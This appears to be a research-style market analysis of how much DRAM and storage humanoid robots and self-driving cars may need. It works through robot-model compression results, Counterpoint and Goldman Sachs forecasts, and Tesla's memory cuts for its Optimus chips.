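Compression can also reduce memory use with little loss of skill. Chen, Chamadol and colleagues (2026), in *Quantizing in the Loop*, stored the weights of π0.5 at about 2 bits each. Their method lets the compressed model attempt tasks, then uses the situations it encounters to decide where rounding errors would do the most harm. On a Jetson AGX Thor, compression cut memory use from 6.65 GB to 3.72 GB. File size fell further, from 6.47 GB to 1.58 GB, because the fast version of the software unpacks the weights when it loads them.

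On a real robot arm, the original model succeeded in 59 of 75 attempts and the compressed model in 58. Both models ran on a workstation GPU, so the test didn't measure their speed on a robot's own computer. With only 75 attempts each, it could also have missed a real drop of ten percentage points. In simulated tasks with altered camera angles and starting positions, which give a more precise comparison, the success rate fell from 76.5% to 74.9%.

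*ActQuant* (2026) reports a similar result with a different method. It reduced π0.5 from 6.7 GB to 2.7 GB, and average success on four tasks with a real robot arm fell from 77.5% to 75.0%.

Smaller computers have little memory to spare. *vla.cpp* (2026), which presents software for running robot models efficiently, reports that five of seven models loaded on the 8 GB Orin Nano. One of them, BitVLA, completed all 200 simulated tasks in its test. BitVLA's own program used about 2.3 GB, but total memory use on the computer peaked at 6.8 GB, partly because other software was running. *EdgeVLN* (2026) describes a model that follows directions in everyday language through a building. Only a version compressed to about 4 bits fitted on a 16 GB Orin NX, where it used 11.35 GB.

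Almost all of these tests involved robot arms or simulations of them. A humanoid that walks, talks and uses both hands has to run more software at once. Even so, an uncompressed π0.5, its supporting software, speech models and a second of camera video would probably fit in 16 GB and would fit comfortably in 32 GB.

### Will robots need more?

The best argument that robots will need more memory is that current models aren't good enough. In Chen and colleagues' hardest real-world task, moving a cube and an apple out of clutter into a box, the uncompressed π0.5 succeeded in only 13 of 25 attempts. Larger models tend to be more capable, and Figure has written that it wants to scale Helix by 1,000 times, though it didn't specify what it would scale.

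Memory bandwidth limits larger robot models well before they fill the memory. Jiang and colleagues calculated speeds for enlarged versions of π0 running at 16 bits on Thor. A version with 9.1 billion parameters would run at 3.9 passes a second. One with 16.7 billion would run at 2.1, although its weights would take up only a quarter of the memory. The largest version, with 81.3 billion parameters, doesn't fit in Thor's 128 GB. It would fit in 200 GB, but at Thor's bandwidth each pass would take at least 1.4 seconds.

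Keeping a longer record of past events could use up memory capacity even faster. A robot tidying a kitchen, for example, should keep track of which cupboards it has already opened. But the processor has to read the stored context as well as the model's weights, so π0 would slow to 1.3 passes a second on Thor with a thousand past moments stored. Developers are therefore likely to store summaries or a few selected images, which take far less space.

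World models also add to a robot's memory needs, but Cosmos 3 Edge, which Nvidia released for Thor in July, has only 4 billion parameters. These take up 8 GB at 16 bits each or 2 GB at 4 bits, so adding the model to a robot would require far less than 200 GB.

Several factors could limit how much memory robots need. Researchers are compressing models and also building much smaller ones. *TurboVLA* (2026) describes a model that runs 32 times a second in less than 1 GB of memory, though on a desktop graphics card with almost four times Thor's bandwidth. Battery life is also a constraint. The H2 Plus carries 0.97 kWh and runs for about three hours, so it uses roughly 320 watts on average. A T5000 at its maximum of 130 watts would account for 40% of that.

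Robots could also leave the large model on a server. Over a good network, this can be faster than running it on board. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a data-center GPU reached over 5G would return π0's movements in 28 milliseconds, compared with 53 on Thor, which contradicts Gasgoo's argument that the round trip takes too long for fine movements. With a slow 4G connection and a distant data center, it would take 273 milliseconds. These calculations assume a steady connection. A robot carrying something heavy can't depend on one, so it would need at least a small model on board. Where remote computing works, it moves memory demand to the data center and also reduces the total, because many robots can share one copy of the weights. The same GPU could run π0 314 times a second, enough for about 30 robots that each need ten passes a second.

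### Is 200 GB a present need?

The 200 GB figure for humanoids is a projection, and none of the robots or robot computers in the tables has that much memory. 권's account of Micron's results supports the reading that the figure was for Level 4 vehicles, with humanoids needing a similar amount later. The research firm Counterpoint estimates an average of 19 GB per humanoid in 2026, which is consistent with the 16 GB machines on sale.

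The projection could still come true, but adding memory chips to today's designs would not be enough. Reading 200 GB ten times a second takes 2,000 GB/s, more than seven times Thor's bandwidth. Robots would need much faster low-power memory, or models that read only part of their weights at each step. One possibility is a version of Figure's two-model design, in which a 100 GB planning model runs once a second, using only 100 GB/s, and a small model handles the movements in between. "Mixture-of-experts" models, which use a fraction of their weights for each token, could also reduce the bandwidth needed. Many large language models already work this way, so a humanoid with 100 GB or more in the 2030s is plausible.

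Most humanoids will probably have much less memory in the next few years. The T3000 and T2000 go on sale in early 2027 with 32 GB and 16 GB, and companies that design robots around them may keep building those robots for several years.

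## Market forecasts and the arithmetic of robot numbers

SK Hynix gave no figures for the growth it described, but Counterpoint Research expects humanoids to use about twenty times as much DRAM in 2030 as in 2026. Even then, that year's humanoids would contain less DRAM than the industry now ships in four hours, and far less than cars already use.

### Counterpoint's forecast

In a forecast published on 11 October 2026, Counterpoint projected that DRAM demand from humanoids would rise from about 8,300 Tbit in 2026 to about 172,000 Tbit in 2030, and average DRAM per robot from 19 GB to 39 GB (권, 2026, *4년 뒤 20배 폭증”…삼전닉스 '로봇 D램' 메모리 새 성장동력 떴다*).

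Counterpoint has published little of its method. The forecast covers the robot's "brain", the main computer that turns sensor data into movement, so it leaves out the smaller computers that control the motors. Counterpoint calls the figure per robot "blended", which presumably means an average across cheap and expensive models. It expects the figure to rise as developers adopt end-to-end models and world models. It also expects demand to grow for Nvidia's GPUs and for the chips that Tesla and the Chinese carmaker XPeng design for themselves.

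Dividing total memory by memory per robot gives the number of robots. At 125 GB per terabit, the 2026 total is about 1.04 million GB, enough for about 55,000 robots with 19 GB each. The 2030 total is 21.5 million GB, enough for about 550,000 robots with 39 GB each. Most of the twentyfold growth comes from a tenfold rise in the number of robots, while memory per robot only doubles. Robot makers would have to increase their shipments by about 78% a year for four years.

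The 19 GB average is consistent with the 16 GB models sold by AgiBot and Unitree, which together have about three-quarters of the market, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). If fewer than 3% of humanoids had a 128 GB Jetson Thor and the rest had 16 GB, that would be enough to raise the average to 19 GB. The 39 GB forecast for 2030 is a little above the 32 GB of Nvidia's coming T3000, but only a fifth of Micron's 200 GB.

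### How many humanoids are there?

Estimates of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 differ widely. Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 worldwide, and another research firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted 19,100. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) gives IDC's world total as nearly 25,000, up 432% on a year earlier. ChinaTechNews reports that a Chinese industry alliance put the number at over 30,000 for Chinese vendors alone. Definitions may explain part of the gap, since each firm has to decide whether to count, for example, a humanoid torso on wheels.

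Two reports of IDC's data also give different shares for China. Koetsier's headline gives 95%, while TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) also gives a figure of just over 19,000 robots. The 95% may count all the robots that Chinese companies made, and the 77.9% only those they sold in China.

Counterpoint's later count fits its forecast of 55,000 humanoids for 2026 well. Manufacturers shipped over 16,000 in the third quarter and over 38,000 in the first nine months, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). To reach the forecast, they would need to ship about 17,000 in the fourth quarter, close to the third-quarter figure. Both the forecast and the count come from Counterpoint, so the match shows only that the firm is consistent. If the Chinese alliance is right, the total for 2026 is considerably higher.

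Parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the third-quarter growth in humanoid robot shipments, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). A robot that greets or performs for visitors can follow a fairly narrow program, without the large onboard model it would need for varied work in a home. Growth of this kind may therefore increase the number of robots faster than the memory in each one.

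Forecasts for 2030 are mostly higher than they were a year ago. Goldman Sachs raised its 2030 forecast from 256,000 humanoids to 890,000, and its 2035 forecast from 1.4 million to 6.5 million, according to 龙 in *高盛将人形机器人市场规模预测上调4倍，电商仓库和汽车生产线最快应用*. The bank's earlier view was also narrower in scope, with a base case on its website of more than 250,000 robots in 2030, almost all of them for industry.

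Morgan Stanley has also revised its forecast for China in 2026, doubling the 14,000 humanoids it expected in January, according to a news item on the Shanghai Stock Exchange's website (2026). IDC's count for China passed the January figure within six months. Morgan Stanley forecasts Chinese shipments of 446,000 in 2030. If China still had 78% of the world market then, the world total would be about 570,000, close to the 550,000 that Counterpoint's figures imply.

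The upgraded forecasts could still be wrong. Goldman also raised its 2026 forecast, from 51,000 humanoids to 75,000. By Counterpoint's count, manufacturers would have to ship 37,000 in the fourth quarter to reach that, more than twice as many as in the third. Goldman's old 2026 forecast may be more accurate.

### Robots' share of world DRAM output

IT之家's *马斯克：为推进Optimus机器人量产，特斯拉AI5芯片内存用量砍半* (2026) reproduced a post on X that put the world's yearly DRAM production at 45 billion GB without giving a source. The user multiplied Micron's figure of 200 GB per robot by 10 billion robots and compared the result, 2 trillion GB, with annual production.

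Market researchers' figures suggest a slightly higher total of about 50 billion GB a year, based on third-quarter shipments of nearly 13 billion GB. This estimate combines two firms' data and could easily be off by 10% or more, but the robots' share is so small that the error hardly matters. If the total were 45 billion GB, each share in the table would be about a ninth higher.

| Forecast of annual shipments | Humanoids | DRAM at 39 GB each (share of today's output) | DRAM at 200 GB each (share of today's output) | Source |
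|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint, 2030 (implied) | 550,000 | 21.5 million GB (0.04%) | 110 million GB (0.2%) | 권 |
| Morgan Stanley, 2030, China only | 446,000 | 17 million GB (0.03%) | 89 million GB (0.2%) | Shanghai Stock Exchange |
| Goldman Sachs, 2030 | 890,000 | 35 million GB (0.07%) | 178 million GB (0.4%) | 龙 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2035 | 6.5 million | 254 million GB (0.5%) | 1.3 billion GB (2.6%) | 龙 |

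These shares are high estimates because they compare the memory needed by future robots with present output. If chipmakers increased output by 20% a year, it would double by 2030 and the shares for that year would halve.

The DRAM in the robots Counterpoint forecasts for 2030 would also be enough for about 2.6 million average phones. Counterpoint puts the average phone's memory at 8.4 GB, according to TMTPost's *Global Average Smartphone Memory Hits 8.4GB by December 2025* (2026). Manufacturers shipped more than 2.6 million phones a day even in the weak third quarter of 2026.

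Ordinary growth in the memory market would add far more demand than robots would by 2030. Kim, SK Hynix's chief financial officer, expects DRAM demand to grow by around 25% in 2027, or about 12.5 billion GB, nearly 600 times the humanoids' total for 2030. Kim's forecast may be too high. In the transcript 董 published, Kim said growth in 2027 would be similar to this year's, but Counterpoint found that DRAM shipments in the third quarter were only about 4% higher than a year before. Growth of 4% would still add 2 billion GB, more than 90 times the robots' total.

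The result is similar in dollars instead of gigabytes. Goldman estimates that each humanoid contains $3,000 to $6,000 or more of semiconductors, including $600 to $800 or more of memory and storage, 龙 reports. At $800 each, 890,000 robots would bring memory makers about $710 million. Counterpoint forecast in June that the combined DRAM and NAND market would reach $1.09 trillion in 2026, according to Bloomingbit, so the robots' share would be about 0.07%. Goldman may have counted some DRAM under computing modules, because Nvidia sells its robot computers with memory on board. But even if memory accounted for the full $6,000 of chips in each robot, the total would be $5.3 billion, or 0.5% of the market.

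Goldman's estimate also casts doubt on Micron's 200 GB as a near-term figure. At the third quarter's average price, $800 buys about 53 GB of DRAM and leaves nothing for storage, while 200 GB costs about $3,000. A robot maker could afford 200 GB only if DRAM became much cheaper or robots became valuable enough to justify the cost.

### How many robots would it take?

If a group of buyers must take 5% of today's DRAM output, or 2.5 billion GB a year, to reasonably count as a driver of demand, it would take 12.5 million humanoids a year with 200 GB each to reach that level. That is more than 200 times the likely number for 2026 and nearly twice Goldman's forecast for 2035. At Counterpoint's figure of 39 GB each, it would take 64 million a year.

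If shipments kept growing at the 78% a year implied by Counterpoint's forecast, they would reach 12.5 million around 2035 or 2036. Growth that fast rarely lasts ten years. Goldman's forecast implies growth of about 86% a year from 2026 to 2030, but only 49% a year over the following five years. DRAM output will probably have grown by then too, which would raise the number of robots needed for a 5% share.

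### Cars could matter much sooner

SK Hynix named autonomous driving alongside robots. PC Gamer reported that Mehrotra said on Micron's March 2026 earnings call that the average car has about 16 GB of DRAM. Manufacturers sell about 90 million new cars a year, which at 16 GB each would use 1.4 billion GB, or nearly 3% of DRAM output. An extra 0.25 GB in each new car would add as much demand as all the humanoids in Counterpoint's forecast for 2030.

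A fully self-driving car needs much more memory. In March Micron put the memory in a Level 4 vehicle at about 300 GB, and in September it said such vehicles typically have over 200 GB. If every new car had 200 GB, the total would be 18 billion GB, or 36% of today's output. At that level, vehicles could fulfill SK Hynix's forecast even if humanoids failed completely.

That calculation, however, assumes that every new car drives itself. In 2026 most Level 4 vehicles belong to robotaxi operators, whose fleets number in the thousands. Ten thousand of these vehicles, with 200 GB each, contain 2 million GB, which is about twice as much as all the humanoids shipped in 2026 but a trivial part of the market. A hundred thousand new Level 4 vehicles a year would use about as much DRAM as the humanoids Counterpoint forecasts for 2030. A million would use 0.4% of today's output. To add 5% to demand, manufacturers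 would have to sell nearly 14 million a year, about 15% of all new cars, in place of today's average cars. A forecast for vehicles therefore depends almost entirely on how soon Level 4 technology moves from taxi fleets into cars that people buy.

Memory demand from cars could also grow substantially without Level 4 vehicles. Better driver assistance and larger screens could double the average car's memory from 16 GB to 32 GB. That would add 1.4 billion GB of demand a year, as much as 7 million humanoids with 200 GB each.

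Mehrotra's June multiples don't help estimate how much DRAM such cars have. Applied to a baseline of 16 GB, they would give 80 GB for an L2+ car and 800 GB for a humanoid, four times Micron's later figure. The multiples may refer mostly to storage.

### NAND storage

Robots could take a somewhat larger share of NAND than of DRAM. Counterpoint's forecast covers only DRAM, but it implies 550,000 robots. They would need 1.1 billion GB of storage with 2 TB each, as in the Unitree G1 EDU, or about 280 million GB with 512 GB each, as in the AgiBot X2 Ultra. If Micron's "several terabytes" means four, they would need 2.2 billion GB.

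IDC's forecast implies shipments of about 1.1 billion phones in 2026. At a conservative 128 GB each, they would use about 140 billion GB of NAND. Robots with 2 TB each would need 0.8% as much, and robots with 4 TB would need 1.6%. PCs and data centers also buy large amounts of NAND, so robots' share of the total would be smaller, probably well under 1% in either case.

### What these estimates could miss

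The forecasts may be too low. *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026), from the semiconductor research firm TechInsights, warns that humanoids, autonomous industrial systems and AI built into other devices are "largely absent from today's demand models", and that memory demand could exceed expectations in the second half of the decade if these products spread the way generative AI did. Forecasters have underestimated humanoids before, as Morgan Stanley did in January. In a Goldman survey, about 40% of executives expect general-purpose robots to automate at least a tenth of their workflows within three to five years.

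Robots would take only a modest share of DRAM in 2030 even if forecasts of their numbers were far too low. If manufacturers shipped 5.5 million humanoids, ten times as many as Counterpoint's figures imply, these would need 0.4% of today's DRAM output at 39 GB each, or 2.2% at 200 GB. Shipments would have to more than triple every year to reach that number. They roughly quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, but from a base of only a few thousand robots in half a year. Generative AI could spread quickly because hundreds of millions of people already had a phone or computer to use it on, whereas a robot maker has to build a new body, with motors, joints and a battery, for every robot it sells.

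The case for robots as a driver of memory demand is much stronger after 2030. Morgan Stanley expects 13 million humanoids in service by 2035 and a billion by mid-century, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). That growth would require an average of 66 million additional robots a year for 15 years, not counting replacements. At 200 GB each, they would use 13 billion GB a year, or about a quarter of today's DRAM output, compared with about 5% at 39 GB each.

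A forecast for 2050 is little guide to the market that chipmakers are building factories for now, though. Memory output would also have grown by then. At only 10% a year, it would reach nearly ten times today's level, and the 200 GB robots would use less than 3% of it. Mehrotra could well be right that demand from robots will last for decades, even if they never become the main source of demand.

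Other kinds of robot are already far more common than humanoids. Amazon alone has over a million at more than 300 sites, 龙 reports. Many do simple transport work that needs little memory, but even if Amazon replaced them all in a single year with robots that had 32 GB each, it would need 32 million GB, or 0.06% of world output. Reaching 1% would take almost 16 million such robots in a year. Consumer products such as robot vacuum cleaners and drones might sell in those numbers, but 32 GB costs nearly $500 at the third quarter's average price, more than many of them sell for.

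Training robots may take more memory than running them. 권 reports that, according to Counterpoint, world models increase the need for storage and computing both in training and on the robot. Each CPU socket in Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks has 1,500 GB of DRAM, so about 700 sockets have as much as all the humanoids of 2026, by Counterpoint's estimate. A data center with 100,000 GPUs and one CPU for every two GPUs would have 75 million GB attached to its CPUs, over three times the total for the robots of 2030, plus a great deal of HBM. If a few companies each used a data center of that size to develop robots, they would affect the memory market much more than the robots would.

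This gives the chipmakers a fair argument that physical AI is bigger than the number of robots suggests. But the memory needed for training doesn't grow in step with robot sales, because a developer can copy a trained model to any number of robots. SK Hynix also separately forecasts growth in data-center infrastructure, so anyone who counts training memory as robot demand has to subtract it from the data-center forecast.

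In a tight market, a small amount of extra demand can still affect prices. When chipmakers can't produce more, prices rise until some buyers give up. If buyers as a whole cut their purchases by only 1% when prices rise by 10%, then 1% more demand raises prices by about 10%. On that assumption, the robots Counterpoint forecasts for 2030 would raise DRAM prices by about 0.4%, or by about 2% if each had 200 GB. Goldman's 890,000 robots, with 200 GB each, would raise them by nearly 4%. Phone makers would notice a 4% increase, though it would be tiny compared with the price rises of 2026.

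The effect also depends on a shortage in 2030, which SK Hynix expects. *AI-Driven Memory Supercycle Continues* (Song, 2026) reports that Counterpoint thinks prices may start to adjust as early as the second half of 2027 if supply expands. With spare factory capacity, chipmakers could supply memory for all the robots in these forecasts without raising prices.

Lee Soo-rim, an analyst at the Korean brokerage DS Investment & Securities, has suggested that faster growth in humanoids could help the memory industry avoid its usual downturns, according to The Korea Daily's *humanoid memory market* (2026). That would require far more robots. IDC expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million fewer phones in 2026 than in 2025. At 8.4 GB each, those phones would have used 1.5 billion GB of DRAM, 70 times as much as Counterpoint expects humanoids to need in 2030.

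## A buyer's response: Tesla cuts the memory planned for Optimus

The day after Micron gave its 200 GB figure, Tesla cut the memory planned for the chips in its humanoid robot, Optimus, by a third. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company had to make sure it could get enough memory to build the robots. The planned amount is still several times what most humanoids on sale have.

### What Tesla changed, and when

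IT之家 reports that on 1 October 2026, US time, Musk reposted the calculation on X that ten billion robots with 200 GB each would need 2 trillion GB of DRAM. He wrote in response that Tesla would cut the memory on its AI5 chip from 144 GB to 72 GB of LPDDR5, and on the later AI6 from 216 GB to 144 GB of LPDDR6. He expected almost no effect on the robot's performance, arguing that bandwidth was more likely than capacity to limit it and that bandwidth would stay the same.

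On 2 October, a day after the 72 GB figure, Musk raised AI5's memory to 96 GB because Tesla would otherwise have been the only company using the least dense version of LPDDR5, according to cnBeta's *马斯克先将特斯拉AI5芯片内存砍半 随后又上调至96GB* (2026). When a part has only one buyer, the chipmaker has nobody else to sell it to, and the buyer can't easily find more of it elsewhere. After this increase, the final cut was a third for both chips, not the half that the first headlines reported for AI5. All these numbers come from Musk's posts, as Tesla has not published a full specification.

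Some November coverage reported Tesla's October cut to the Optimus chips' memory as if it were new. *메모리 부족에 옵티머스 '다이어트'…AI6 D램 216→144GB* (박, 2026) presented the AI6 reduction on 5 November as that day's industry news, though further down it dates Musk's post to October. Tesla also renamed the chips that month to SI5 and SI6, for "super intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap*.

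Tesla made a new cut in November, but to a chip for cars. On 22 November Musk wrote that Tesla had reduced the memory in AI4.5, a planned upgrade of the AI4 chip in its current cars, from 32 GB to 24 GB. "RAM is super expensive," he wrote, adding that 32 GB was hard to use anyway with the bandwidth available (Faisal, 2026, *Tesla Scraps AI4.5 Self-Driving Chip as Memory Squeeze Bites*). The same day he wrote that memory and storage prices had doubled the cost of the AI4 computer (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Tesla's AI4 computer now costs twice as much*).

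Ten days later, The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Musk had abandoned AI4.5. According to Faisal's summary of that report, Tesla had switched the chip to LPDDR5X, a faster version of LPDDR5, to save energy, and the chip then could not move data quickly enough. Tesla has not confirmed this. The reported cause was technical, although Faisal's headline links the cancellation to the memory shortage. Only the earlier cut to 24 GB is evidence that Tesla was responding to price.

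| Chip | Main use | Earlier plan, per chip | Revised plan, per chip | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI5 | Optimus, AI training | 144 GB | 72 GB, then 96 GB | −33% | cnBeta |
| AI6 | Optimus, data centers | 216 GB | 144 GB | −33% | IT之家 |
| AI4.5 | Cars | 32 GB | 24 GB, before the reported cancellation | −25% | Faisal |

All three cuts were to plans, not to products already on sale. Each car has two AI4 chips, with 16 GB per chip. Electrek (2026) reported that Musk had announced an upgrade in April to 32 GB per chip, or 64 GB per car. At 24 GB, AI4.5 would still have had 50% more memory than AI4.

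If Tesla has cancelled AI4.5, its cars will stay at 32 GB of memory for now instead of going to 48 GB. For every million cars, that removes 16 million GB of planned demand, about three-quarters of what Counterpoint expects all the world's humanoids to need in 2030. Some of that demand could return. Faisal says Tesla is considering simpler, lower-power versions of AI5 and AI6 for cars, because the existing designs use enough power to shorten driving range.

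### Which robots will use the chips

Musk has said that AI5 is meant for Optimus, without naming a generation of the robot. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla’s AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4’s Raw* (2026) reports that the chip's first uses will be Optimus and Tesla's own AI training clusters, so some AI5 memory will go to data centers. AI5 should enter production in the second quarter of 2027, and large-scale production of Optimus should follow around the fourth quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026). Tesla is already building robots at its factory in Fremont, California. These must use an older chip, probably AI4, unless they use early samples of AI5. Notebookcheck reports that AI6 will not reach Tesla's robots before 2028.

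Musk also didn't say in his October posts how many chips each robot will have, which greatly affects any comparison with Micron's forecast. A robot with one AI5 would have 96 GB, less than half of Micron's 200 GB. A robot with two would have 192 GB, close to Micron's figure and down from 288 GB under the original plan. 박 treats the memory on one chip as the memory in one robot. That is the simplest reading, but Tesla's cars use two AI4 chips, and cnBeta mentions that Musk has discussed a two-chip configuration of AI5.

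### How capacity can fall while bandwidth stays the same

Memory bandwidth depends on how many data lines connect the memory to the processor and how fast each line runs. Capacity depends on how many memory cells the package contains. A chipmaker can reduce a package's capacity without changing its connections by stacking fewer layers of silicon or using layers with fewer cells.

AI5 seems to allow this kind of substitution. The sample Musk showed in April had 12 SK Hynix memory packages around the processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry*. If the production version also has 12, each package would hold 12 GB for a total of 144 GB, 8 GB for 96 GB or 6 GB for 72 GB.

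Tesla has not published the chip's bandwidth, but an example shows how using smaller packages would preserve it. If each package has 64 data lines carrying 6.4 gigabits per second each, one package delivers 51.2 GB/s and all twelve deliver 614 GB/s, whether they hold 6, 8 or 12 GB each. Removing four of the 12 GB packages would also have cut the memory from 144 GB to 96 GB, but it would have reduced the bandwidth by a third, to 410 GB/s.

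Nvidia's T4000 and T5000 robot computers already have different memory capacities but the same bandwidth. There is no technical reason to doubt Musk's statement that AI5 keeps its bandwidth, although nobody outside Tesla and its suppliers can check it yet.

### Does bandwidth matter more than capacity?

Musk's argument is strong for a robot that runs one large model and reads all of it for every action. At 614 GB/s, a processor can read a model of at most 61 GB ten times a second. That model would fit in 72 GB, leaving 11 GB for other software. Memory beyond 72 GB would hold data that the processor could not read in each cycle.

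Tom's Hardware estimated a higher bandwidth, between 768 and 1,536 GB/s, but this estimate probably doesn't apply to the production chip. It assumes that the 12 packages are GDDR, a fast, power-hungry kind of DRAM used for graphics. GDDR packages usually hold only 2 or 3 GB, so twelve of them could not hold even 72 GB, whereas the LPDDR5 that Musk named could. If the bandwidth did reach 1,536 GB/s, the processor could read 154 GB ten times a second, and a 96 GB memory would become the tighter limit.

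Capacity also matters more when a robot reads different parts of its memory at different rates. An 80 GB planning model that ran once a second would use only 80 GB/s of bandwidth. It would have fitted easily in the original AI5, with room for a second model to control movement. It wouldn't fit in 72 GB, and in 96 GB it would leave 16 GB for everything else. Tesla also can't add memory to a finished robot the way it could install new software, so a robot built in 2027 would have to run the models of 2030 with its original memory.

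The reported end of AI4.5 gives Musk's view some support. Tesla continued with the chip after cutting its planned memory by a quarter, but dropped it when data moved too slowly. This also raises a concern about AI5, because AI4.5's trouble reportedly began when Tesla replaced the GDDR6 used in AI4 with low-power memory, the type that AI5 will use. *메모리 너무 비싸"…테슬라, AI6 이어 AI4.5도 용량 25% 축소설* (박, 2026) describes LPDDR5X as faster than the memory it replaced, which is hard to reconcile with The Information's account. AI5 may avoid the problem by having more packages and therefore more data lines, but this won't be clear until Tesla publishes the chip's bandwidth or someone measures it.

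The claim that the cut will hardly affect Optimus is untested on production robots. A good test would give robots with 72, 96 and 144 GB the best software that fits in each one's memory, then compare how often they complete varied household or factory tasks and how quickly they react. Running the same software on all three would not show what a larger model could do, because if the software fits in 72 GB, the robots would perform alike. Tesla could also slow the memory down while keeping its capacity the same. If Musk is right, cutting bandwidth by a third should reduce performance much more than cutting capacity by a third.

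Outsiders will probably have to infer the reason for the cut from Tesla's later choices. If memory becomes cheap again and Tesla goes back to 144 GB for AI5, the extra capacity was useful and the company gave it up because of the shortage. If Tesla stays at 96 GB despite cheaper memory, that would suggest the original plan was too generous.

Better software could also reduce the need for memory. At Tesla's annual meeting in December, Musk said that the company's self-driving software now runs about ten times more efficiently on AI4 than at the start of 2025, according to IT之家's *马斯克：特斯拉AI4芯片潜力还没榨干，AI5先给Optimus人形机器人用* (2026). The gain may be in computing rather than memory, but gains of this size make it easier for a designer to accept a chip with lower specifications.

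### More robots from the same memory

A robot maker that can buy only a fixed amount of memory can build more robots by putting less memory in each. The table shows how many AI5 chips Tesla could equip with 14.4 million GB. The costs are based on the average third-quarter DRAM price of about $15 per GB, and Tesla may pay more or less.

| Memory per AI5 chip | Chips equipped | DRAM cost per chip |
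|---|---|---|
| 144 GB | 100,000 | $2,160 |
| 96 GB | 150,000 | $1,440 |
| 72 GB | 200,000 | $1,080 |

Going from 144 GB to 96 GB lets Tesla equip 50% more chips with the same memory supply and saves $720 per chip. Going from 72 GB back to 96 GB reduced the number of chips it could equip by a quarter and added $360 to each one. Tesla evidently thought a common part was worth that tradeoff. Buyers can choose only the memory sizes that chipmakers are willing to produce in volume.

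Whether the cut reduces total demand for memory depends on what limits production. If memory is the bottleneck, Tesla will still buy all 14.4 million GB and build more robots with it. If Tesla is short of motors, hands or customers instead, it will build the same number of robots and buy a third less memory. Musk's explanation implies that he expects memory to be the bottleneck, but large-scale production is about a year away even on his own timetable, so something else could easily limit production first.

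Even after the cut, Tesla's plans are large compared with independent forecasts. EconoTimes reports that the company is aiming for capacity to build a million robots a year at Fremont. With one 96 GB chip each, those robots would need 96 million GB a year. That is more than four times Counterpoint's forecast for all humanoids in 2030, so Counterpoint can't be expecting Tesla to fill that capacity by then. Even 96 million GB would be only about 0.2% of today's annual DRAM output.

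### Are robot makers already competing for memory?

Tesla's decision is good evidence that they are, because the company is better placed than most to get supplies. *Tesla names TSMC, Samsung, Micron as key partners for Optimus robot scale-up* (Chen, 2026) reports that on an earnings call in July, Musk named the memory makers Samsung and Micron, along with the chip manufacturer TSMC, as critical partners for Optimus. Basenor's *Tesla's Micron Memory Deal*, a weaker source because it is a vendor's blog, reports that Musk also said Tesla had secured an allocation of memory from Micron on "reasonable terms". If Tesla still felt it had to economize, a start-up building a few thousand robots is likely to be in a worse position.

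Most of the competing demand for LPDDR comes from phones and AI servers. One AI5 chip needs as much memory as six to eight Galaxy S26 Ultra phones, which 박 lists with 12 or 16 GB each.

There is less evidence about other robot makers. UBTech and Agile Robots switched to Nvidia computers with half the memory, a proportionally larger cut than Tesla's. Because they buy finished modules, they can choose only among the few sizes Nvidia sells, while Tesla designs its own chips and can change the memory before production starts.

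Other companies are trying to secure more supply. 박 reports that makers of cars, phones, robots and other devices with onboard AI are now asking memory makers for the kind of long-term agreements that cloud companies were already signing. The article quotes an unnamed industry source and names no robot company, so it shows interest in such contracts but not how many robot makers have one.

### Memory per robot depends on price

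Musk cited both supply and cost for the October cut, but his posts don't show how much each mattered. His remark about AI4 does show how strong price pressure has become. Counterpoint's figures imply that the average price of DRAM rose about four and a half times in the year to the third quarter. If Tesla's memory and storage rose by the same factor and nothing else changed, their share of the AI4 computer's cost would have risen from about 29% to about 64%, making them the first place an engineer would look for savings.

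The AI5 cut gives a rough idea of how strongly a robot maker responds to memory prices. Tesla cut the memory per chip by one-third after prices rose to four and a half times their earlier level, which is equivalent to a cut of about 2.5% for every 10% rise in price. This estimate assumes that Tesla drew up its 144 GB plan at the old prices and that price alone caused the cut, neither of which is certain. It is much larger than the 1% assumed earlier for memory buyers as a whole. The change was easy for Tesla because it had no robots in mass production to redesign.

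Memory makers can earn more from each robot even if it uses less memory. At prices from a year ago, 144 GB would have cost about $480, a third of what 96 GB costs now. A forecast in dollars could therefore prove accurate even if one in gigabytes proved too high.

Forecasts that multiply the number of robots by a fixed amount of memory leave out this response. Micron expects about 200 GB per robot toward the end of the decade, when SK Hynix expects memory to be scarce. If designers would choose 200 GB at normal prices, a cut like Tesla's would reduce that to about 133 GB. Robots with the full 200 GB are more likely once new factories have made memory cheaper, and by then chipmakers would have less trouble supplying the memory.

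## What the chipmakers are selling, building and developing

Memory makers have already promised much of their output for the next few years, mostly to companies that run AI data centers. Micron has also signed contracts with suppliers to carmakers, but none of the three companies has named a robot maker as a customer. All three are in the early stages of developing memory for robots.

### Long-term agreements

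By late October 2026 SK Hynix had signed long-term agreements with 14 customers, including the large cloud companies, up from about ten in July. The agreements usually last five years. They cover more than half of SK Hynix's total capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to the release that 杨 reproduced.

Prices under the agreements follow the market within a range that SK Hynix negotiates with each customer, according to 권's (2026) report on the analysts' call, *SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*. Suppose the range for a product is $8 to $16 per GB. The customer pays $12 if the market price is $12, $16 if it is $20, and $8 if it is $5. The ceiling protects the customer if the shortage worsens, and the floor protects SK Hynix in a slump. SK Hynix did not tell analysts where its floors are, and they could be far below today's prices.

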